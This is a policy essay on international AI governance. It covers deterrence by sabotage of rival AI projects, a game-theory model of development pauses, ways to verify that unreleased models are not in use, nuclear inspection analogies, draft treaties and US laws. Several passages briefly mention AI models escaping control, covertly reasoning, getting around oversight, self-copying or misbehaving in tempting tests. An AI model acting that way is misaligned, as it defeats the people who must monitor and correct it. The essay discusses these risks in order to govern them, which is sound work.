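Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that fear of a dominant rival could restrain governments instead of driving them to race. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that tries to dominate others through AI should expect them to sabotage the project, and so has less reason to try. The argument has four premises:

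1. A country with vastly better AI threatens the survival of others, whether it controls that AI or loses control of it.
2. Governments can learn enough about each other's projects to recognise such an attempt.
3. They can sabotage a project fairly easily.
4. The project's owner can't protect it well enough to prevent this.

Sabotage could start with spies learning how a project works. Insiders or hackers might then quietly damage the training data or slow the training run. If that failed, a government could openly launch a cyberattack on the cooling or power supply. It could escalate further to missile strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary, or to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

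They doubt that any country could protect its AI project from attack. Hypersonic missiles can hit data centres above ground. Building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an attempt at dominance that happens inside a developer. They imagine a model that does AI research 100 times as fast as a person, running as 10,000 copies that design their own successors. Withholding such a model from the public would not protect it under MAIM. They want governments to spare data centres that only serve customers, so a company that moved its chips from customers to secret research might look more threatening.

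MAIM also involves coercion, because a government could threaten sabotage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues would welcome this, since inspectors could show that a project is harmless. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

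### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that rivals may not be able to see the progress they are supposed to deter. Even fairly good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. In an invented example, one in 20 large AI projects is an attempt at dominance, and a spy agency recognises 80 per cent of these attempts but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless projects. Of every 1,000 projects, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95, so about 70 per cent of the flagged projects would be harmless.

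Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that AI projects are probably visible and easy to sabotage today, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. They also point out that for MAIM (deterrence by threat of sabotage) to work, a project's security would have to keep out criminals and terrorists but let rival governments in. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly that level of security now. The stronger security that many experts recommend would reduce the risk of theft but also make MAIM less reliable.

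Governments would also find it hard to decide what should trigger an attack. Inspectors could measure whether Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, but AI research has no equivalent threshold. AI already speeds up Anthropic's research, so a government that struck now would be attacking what is becoming ordinary practice in the industry. A government that waited for a tenfold speed-up might act too late, and it couldn't measure the speed-up from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe setting such thresholds as a "wicked" problem, one with no clear criteria for success.

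Covert sabotage is also limited as a deterrent because the target may not recognise it as an attack. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which helps an attacker to hide, but a developer that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will repair the damage and carry on. To deter anyone, a government must make its willingness to attack known, which also gives the target a reason to improve its defences.

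If those defences became good enough to stop sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls this dangerously unstable. OpenAI has already moved its frontier training offline to keep its own models from escaping, which should also make remote attacks harder. Insiders could still do damage, so missiles are not yet the only option.

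Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage. They rate the risk of losing control of AI in that world as medium, compared with high if the US government raced to build advanced AI. So MAIM might reduce the risk of losing control by increasing the risk of war. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument that no superpower would remain passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. That argument gives good reason to expect attempts at sabotage, but weaker reason to expect a stable peace, which would also require governments to judge each other's progress correctly.

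### State hazard and step hazard

Rivals could instead agree to stop developing more capable AI. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), models a pause in which two countries do this but continue safety research. The pause covers development, so it goes much further than a ban on releasing models.

Gan divides the danger of AI into two parts. State hazard comes from using a model at its present level of capability, and it builds up for as long as the model stays in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, because nobody can be sure how it will behave, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Together they give the chance of a catastrophe per month:

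λ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 (AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). The state hazard at that capability is h(F). The step hazard is k(F), the danger per unit of progress, multiplied by dF/dt, the speed of progress. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards.

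When development stops, dF/dt becomes zero and the step hazard disappears. The state hazard remains because the existing model is still in use, but it falls as researchers learn to make the model safer. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the state hazard to about 36 per cent of its earlier level. The table applies this to a hypothetical case in which the two hazards start equal.

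| Time | State hazard per month | Step hazard per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the pause | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Start of the pause | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| After one year of pause and safety research | 0.36% | 0 | 0.36% |

Over that year, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 7 per cent with safety research and 11 per cent without it. A pause therefore still carries risk, and a developer could reduce the state hazard further by using the model less.

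### How the time to respond shrinks

Either country could cheat by continuing to develop AI in secret. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

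That catch-up time falls during the pause, although neither country's models improve. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that starts cheating later can do more research each month. A country that started cheating after two years of pause would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

Gan counts the response window from when cheating begins, not from when it is detected, so in this example the window is the whole catch-up time. If cheating begins a year into the pause and inspectors take five months to discover it, the leader has only 3.61 of the 8.61 months left to respond. If inspectors take ten months, the follower will already have overtaken the leader.

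To work out when an agreement would fail, Gan gives each outcome a value for each country:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Cheating without being stopped in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the other country cheats | 0.6 |

Suppose inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the cheating country needs w months to catch up. The chance that they miss it for the whole period is e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the other country resumes development and both end up racing. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

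2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This means mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. So m can't exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556, and the window w must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months, for the agreement to hold.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Value of pausing after monitoring costs | Can the agreement hold? |
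|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating becomes so burdensome that both countries would rather race. Plan A, a proposed pause between the United States and China, would have to last five years.

Even if an agreement makes cheating a bad choice, it offers limited protection against a leader who cheats out of overconfidence or fear. Countries have reason not to cheat because the agreement is worth nearly as much as a successful breakout, and getting caught would leave them much worse off. But at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time, so the inspectors would probably be too late. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for at the start would only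 reduce the chance of success to about 51 per cent.

### How far to trust the 18.9 months

Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of real countries or risks. Changing the numbers moves the date a great deal.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
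| A country needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal computing power and copies nothing | Never holds |

Another assumption in the model is that being overtaken is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader still reaches the end of the capability scale first. Overtaking the leader would then matter only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

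In the simulation, the benefit of a pause also depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can, a two-year pause by both countries lowers the chance of a global catastrophe to 7 per cent, from 80 per cent if both race. If each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes too, the chance after the same pause is 79 per cent.

The result more likely to hold up is that the time to respond can shrink even while everyone complies with the agreement. Negotiators would need to tighten the initial inspection schedule later or limit the growth of computing power. Better algorithms could also shorten the response time, since they let a country make the same progress with fewer chips.

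### What a ban on release would leave open

An agreement that banned release but allowed research to continue would leave the step hazard in place. It would remove only the part of the state hazard that comes from public use, because developers would still run their models internally.

Gan's scenario can give a rough idea of how much this matters. In that scenario, if one country develops AI at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 75 per cent, split equally between the two kinds of hazard. That figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range that starts at 25 per cent. The table shows the chance of catastrophe that would remain if a release ban reduced the state hazard and changed nothing else.

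| State hazard removed by the ban | Remaining chance if it starts at 75% | Remaining chance if it starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% |
| Half | 65% | 19% |
| All | 50% | 13% |

The last row is unrealistically favourable because it assumes internal use is harmless. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from public misuse would expect a larger benefit, because the state hazard would then be more than half of the total.

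A country could also break a release ban faster than a development pause, because it would already have the better model instead of needing months to train it. Other countries would notice a public release at once but couldn't recall published weights, and they might never notice secret military use. If they had one day to respond instead of 12 months, inspectors would need to discover cheating at a rate of more than 11 times a month under Gan's formula. At the assumed price, this would cost about 200 times what either country gains from the agreement.

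Rivals might also suspect that the ban was meant to keep them behind. Ideas spread more slowly when nobody outside a company can use its models. Suppose a leading country advances by three units a month, while a follower gains one unit from its own research and closes 10 per cent of the gap by copying. The gap settles at 20 units, where both advance at the same rate. If a release ban halved the rate of copying, the gap would grow to 40 units, and the follower would be about 13 months behind instead of seven. The public in both countries would be safer from misuse, but the follower's government would have more reason to spy, race or attack.

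Negotiators could reduce this problem by also banning the use of unreleased models for AI research. The step hazard would then grow more slowly, and developers could still use their models for other work. But inspectors would have to tell the two kinds of work apart, even when both run on the same chips.

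## How outsiders could verify that a model is not deployed

The evidence outsiders should look for depends on what the developer claims. They can check whether the developer is following a ban on public release by trying to buy access to the model and searching for its weights online. They can't check a ban on internal use this way, because only the developer can see what its own staff and agents are doing.

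| The developer's claim | Best evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| It never trained such a model | Records of every large cluster, checked against chip sales, electricity use and saved stages of training | A secret cluster, a cheaper training method or a run disguised as other work |
| It deleted the weights | Witnessed erasure of known storage devices, and interviews with staff | One copy that the inspectors don't know about |
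| It stores the weights but doesn't run them | An encrypted file that the developer can't open alone, and accounts of what its chips were doing | A second copy, run on chips outside those accounts |
| It runs the model only for permitted uses | Logs of each task, with a sample that the inspectors repeat themselves | Missing logs, or banned work that looks like permitted work |

The claim about training is the easiest to support, because a frontier run has usually taken thousands of chips for weeks. A developer can save the weights at intervals during each run and keep the data it used between saves. Inspectors can pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training for each one and compare the results with the saved weights. A close match is good evidence that the chips did what the developer reported, but it isn't evidence about chips the developer didn't declare.

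A developer that stores a model can encrypt the file and give an outside inspector part of the key, so that its staff can't open the file without the inspector, but this protects only that copy. Developers can also make honest mistakes about what is running. OpenAI, for example, overlooked a related version of the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

Permitted uses are the hardest to check, because inspectors have to judge what the work was for. For example, Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve the next one. Inspectors would want to know which code and data the model's agents could reach during that time, and which files they changed. Anthropic would have broken its rule if an agent edited the training code on the third day, but the case would be much less clear if the agent sped up a general programming tool that the training team also used.

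### How nuclear inspectors check a state's claims

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) looks at how governments have handled similar problems with nuclear technology. All but ten states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. These states must declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and IAEA inspectors visit the declared sites to measure the material, check the buildings' layout and install surveillance equipment.

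Inspectors can do this because material doesn't appear or vanish. For any plant:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the month with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35, it should have 105 left. If inspectors measure only 97, then 8 kilograms are missing, roughly what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. This method is weaker at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. So inspectors also rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

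The IAEA times its checks to how quickly a state could turn its nuclear material into a weapon. Its traditional goal is to detect diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

Under the same principle, inspectors would need continuous monitoring equipment for an AI developer that has stored its weights. The developer needs only minutes or hours to run them, so even a daily inspection could come too late. A developer that has deleted its weights needs longer because it must retrain the model. In the earlier example, retraining took 29 days on 100,000 chips, so a visit every two weeks would catch it about halfway through. Two years later, with better training methods, the same run took 19 hours. Inspectors would have to keep increasing the frequency of their visits as retraining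 became faster.

Besides checking declared sites, the IAEA has to find secret ones. For this it depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes it much easier for inspectors to investigate a suspicious site.

### Which nuclear lessons have held up

Baker's clearest warning is about undeclared sites. The IAEA's earlier system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. The weapons programmes at those secret sites were all abandoned or discovered before they produced a bomb, but Iraq came so close that governments greatly strengthened the system.

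Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021, and by November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant was. War and Iran's refusal of access explain much of that. AI inspectors could also lose access in a crisis, when they would need it most.

Baker also found no known major failures in the strongest system of each kind. This is limited evidence that those systems work, because few states are known to have attempted a serious violation, and nobody can count the violations that went unnoticed. Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee compliance. The United States accused Russia of building a missile banned by their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

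Baker's optimism about AI verification depends on engineers preparing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and on governments starting with a limited system that they could expand quickly. Nuclear inspections also started small and expanded. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a state, while the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

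The first preparation is unfinished. In a July 2026 podcast interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was still urging engineers to build and test verification devices and privacy-preserving audit tools (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Recent US state laws may be a small start on the second preparation, since they require developers to report on internal use, but they don't provide for inspectors.

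Two of Baker's assumptions have become less accurate. In 2023 AI security was a fairly low priority for governments, so they were unlikely to accept costly inspections. By June 2026 the US government was worried enough to restrict who could use two of Anthropic's models, which suggests that governments are now more likely to accept verification. On the other hand, Baker discusses training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and better algorithms are steadily reducing that number. Baker also doesn't cover rules on how developers use a finished model, which takes far fewer chips than training one.

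### Finding a banned model among a million chips

A model in use is harder to find than a training run. For example, suppose eight chips can serve 50 copies of a model. A developer would then need 1,600 chips to run 10,000 copies, or 0.16 per cent of a fleet of a million.

The fleet has 125,000 servers with eight chips each. Inspectors pick servers at random and always recognise banned work when they see it. The last column shows how many servers they must check for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one doing banned work.

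| Banned activity | Chips in use | Share of the fleet | Servers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days | 100,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 10,000 copies of a model | 1,600 | 0.16% | About 1,900 |
| 1,000 copies | 160 | 0.016% | About 17,400 |
| 50 copies | 8 | 0.0008% | 118,750 |

Random checks would work quite well against 10,000 copies if inspectors could recognise the model. But a chip running a banned model does much the same arithmetic as one running a permitted model. To tell them apart, inspectors could compare the weights on the chip with those of the declared models, but this would give them access to the developer's most valuable files. They could instead rerun a sample of the recorded work on a declared model and check whether it gives the same answers. The developer could also switch off the banned copies when inspectors arrive, so a visit is much less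 useful than a tamper-resistant recorder that stays on the server.

Inspectors who tracked chip-hours the way nuclear inspectors track material could miss the hidden copies. A million chips provide 24 million chip-hours a day, and the 10,000 hidden copies use 38,400 of them. If the developer's records of training, customer use and idle time are accurate only to within 1 per cent, they could be off by 240,000 chip-hours a day, more than six times what the hidden copies need.

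A developer could try to hide its training run on the same 1,600 chips, but the run would then take about five years. This is the main reason a ban on large training runs is easier to enforce than a ban on use. That advantage could disappear if training methods improve quickly. If they improve sixfold a year, after two years the run would take only about 50 days on the same chips.

Verifying a ban on use also takes longer and is more intrusive than verifying a ban on training. Inspectors have to keep watching for as long as a copy of the model might exist, whereas they can stop monitoring a training run once it ends. If the ban covers only some uses, they also have to look at what the model is being asked to do, which may include private work for customers. Verifying a training ban doesn't require reading those requests.

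Reinforcement learning makes even the training ban harder to verify. During this stage of training, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, and a chip running those attempts looks very much like one serving customers. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to detect that the weights were changing from day to day.

### Why no inspection can prove that every copy is gone

Inspectors can prove that a developer has erased a particular storage device. They send the device enough random data to fill it, and later ask for all of it back. A device with no spare space can return the data only if it has overwritten everything else, including any weights.

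The proof applies only to devices the inspectors know about. A one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, and a large company may also have backups with cloud providers or copies with partners. Copying a file leaves no shortfall in the inventory for inspectors to find, whereas moving nuclear material would. To prove that no copy survives, inspectors would have to search every storage device in the world at the same time.

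A search can still be worthwhile, because it is good at finding copies that staff forgot about, though poor at finding copies the company is hiding. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a copy exists, and they search 99 per cent of the company's storage and find nothing. If any remaining copy is a forgotten one that could be anywhere, the chance that it exists falls to about 0.25 per cent. If the company is hiding a copy and has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it out of the search, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent.

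Employee testimony is often better evidence when a company may be lying about whether it uses a model. Several engineers would probably have to know about a secret copy that the company used for anything important, and any of them might report it. Testimony is less likely to reveal a copy that one person keeps on a drive, because that person needs no help to keep it.

Developers could make it easier to believe that they had deleted a model by limiting copies from the beginning. If the weights never left a monitored and encrypted system, destroying every copy of the key would make all the files useless. But inspectors would need to monitor the system from the training run onward, so the method wouldn't work for models that companies have already trained.

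### A draft treaty and Plan A

Two detailed proposals address the problem of verification between the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the two governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

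The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 100 times higher than the treaty's limit.

Governments would locate existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity use and surprise inspections, then move those chips into monitored facilities. They would also track new chips from production onwards, which is practical because few companies make them. Monitors would first check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones.

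That first check could miss an unreleased model. If a company had finished the model before the treaty began, running it would count as using an existing model. Scher and colleagues also want monitors to confirm that chips do only acceptable work, but that is the harder task in the million-chip example. To do it, monitors would need at least a list of every model each company held when the treaty began.

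The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify, such as work on better training algorithms. Governments would check compliance with this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues thought their proposal was technically sufficient in 2025 but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. A hidden cluster of 1,600 of the chips from the earlier example could reach the 10^24 limit in 18 days, so governments would have to find even clusters that small.

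Plan A would let AI research continue, but more slowly and in public. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train models and what happens in their research clusters, but conversations with customers would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies and let other countries verify what those companies were doing. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

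| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Banned above 10^24 operations | Slowed, with agreed pauses |
| Chips | Governments locate existing chips and track new ones | Countries declare and monitor large data centres |
| AI research | Bans work that leads towards superintelligence | Allowed, but companies must publish it |
| Use by customers | Existing models stay available, on monitored chips | Private |
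| Company secrets | Inspections may leak some | Companies give most of them up |

Kokotajlo argues that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the public ones. That is plausible for training better models, but less reassuring about a model that already exists. In a country with a million chips, the 1 per cent outside large data centres would be 10,000, enough to run 62,500 copies of the model in the earlier example.

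Customer privacy also limits verification, because a developer could disguise its own research agents as paying customers. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop add-on devices that would let chips run models but not train them. These devices would prevent secret training on the customers' chips, but agents could still use the chips to write training code or plan experiments, since neither requires training a model.

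Plan A is still better suited to checking internal use, because it opens up the research clusters where the most worrying use happens, so anyone could look for signs that a company was using a model its publications didn't mention. The draft treaty is better at limiting how many chips stay hidden.

The two proposals also handle secrets in opposite ways. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information and list this among the treaty's drawbacks. Baker thinks good technical methods could make this risk tolerable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Under Plan A, inspectors have much less to leak because the research is already public. But publication gives every government and company the knowledge it would need if the deal broke down.

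Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised this objection. One expected researchers to discover and freely publish a training method efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Monitoring large data centres would then achieve little. This commenter wanted to restrict who could learn about such methods and to station American and Chinese officials permanently in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then know the method and could use it in secret.

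One of Plan A's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but was open to such restrictions if they became politically possible. Another commenter thought the danger was smaller because about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, monitoring chips would also slow the discovery of better methods.

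Neither proposal is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, and Plan A puts the chance of something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

### What the law requires for unreleased models

Existing laws require developers to describe the risks of internal use but give outsiders little means of checking those descriptions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, have nearly identical provisions that require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. Developers must also review their safeguards before they release a model or "use it extensively internally".

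The European Union's AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that this would cover most models a developer uses in its own operations, because the exemption for scientific research is narrow. Delaney and colleagues think this is less clear. The EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, binds only companies that sign it. Those companies commit to managing risks throughout a model's life and guarding against sabotage or self-copying by models.

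| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information on internal use | Confidential risk summary, normally every three months | The same | General safety framework, with a detailed report only once a model reaches the market |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

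The January 2026 study of these rules found three gaps, including unclear scope. Neither state law defines "extensively", so a developer could run a model for months and still describe the work as testing.

Timing is another problem, because laws written for products are designed for a company that finishes a model, has it assessed and then puts it to use. Inside a company, staff may fine-tune a model every day and keep connecting it to new tools. A model assessed in January could be far more capable by March, even if no single change was large enough to report. The state laws let each developer decide which changes count, and the EU code also relies heavily on the developer's judgement.

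Regulators may not know a model exists, which is the most serious gap for verification. Customers and independent researchers notice problems with a public model, but not with an internal one. New York requires large developers to register and renew every two years, so it will know which companies to ask, but they don't have to list their internal models. Both states receive summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither law sets up a way to check the summaries. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data.

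California protects some employees who report dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. New York's act has no equivalent protection. This difference matters because a regulator may only be able to learn about a hidden copy or an undisclosed use from a whistleblower.

In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a common standard for these reports. A developer would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and explain why this was safe. The report would cover harmful acts by the model and by insiders, and address the same three questions about each.

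| | Harm by the model itself | Harm by an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | How good it is at AI research, and whether it can reason covertly | How much more it helps with weapons or hacking than public models do |
| Motive | Whether it misbehaves in tests designed to tempt it | How the company vets staff, and past security violations |
| Opportunity | What the model can access and how the company monitors it | How many people have each level of access |

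Most of the information on insiders would go to regulators in confidence, because a malicious employee could use it as a guide. The proposal would fill a gap in the state laws, which require companies to follow their own safety plans but set no minimum standard for them.

Reports on internal models would mainly help outsiders check claims about permitted uses. For example, a regulator could compare a list of what agents may access with the company's login records. But the reports usually need to cover only the most capable or riskiest internal model, and the company decides which one qualifies, so outsiders can't use them to discover a model the company leaves out.

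### US government limits on particular releases

The federal government intervened in several releases during 2026. On 2 June, the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model under development was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order did not authorise mandatory licensing.

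On 12 June the administration went much further and ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It had released Fable widely only that week. The company complained that the directive did not specify the security concern, and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

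The restrictions ended on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Meanwhile, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI had agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

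These cases show that a government can take a model off the market within hours, and that anyone can confirm it by trying to log in. But outsiders can't tell from a failed login whether Anthropic's staff also stopped using the models.

The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a description of it as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and adds that it places no restrictions on open models after their release. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

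*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The June directive supports this, because a developer that refuses to cooperate knows the government might act against its next product. That threat is much weaker against a developer that doesn't plan to release its model.

### Bills before Congress

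Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. As introduced, the bill would require large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Audits could provide the outside check that the state laws lack, provided auditors could see internal models and the records of how staff use them.

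The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that had appeared only seven weeks earlier (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). The draft would also have placed a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This could remove state rules on internal use before a federal system was ready to replace them.

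The narrower AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Congress would learn about an internal model only after it had caused a known accident.

An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. It would also forbid developers to deploy a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a developer could ignore the requirement for years without penalty if it gave nobody outside the company access to the model. The department would also have to know about the developer before it could demand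 anything.

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.
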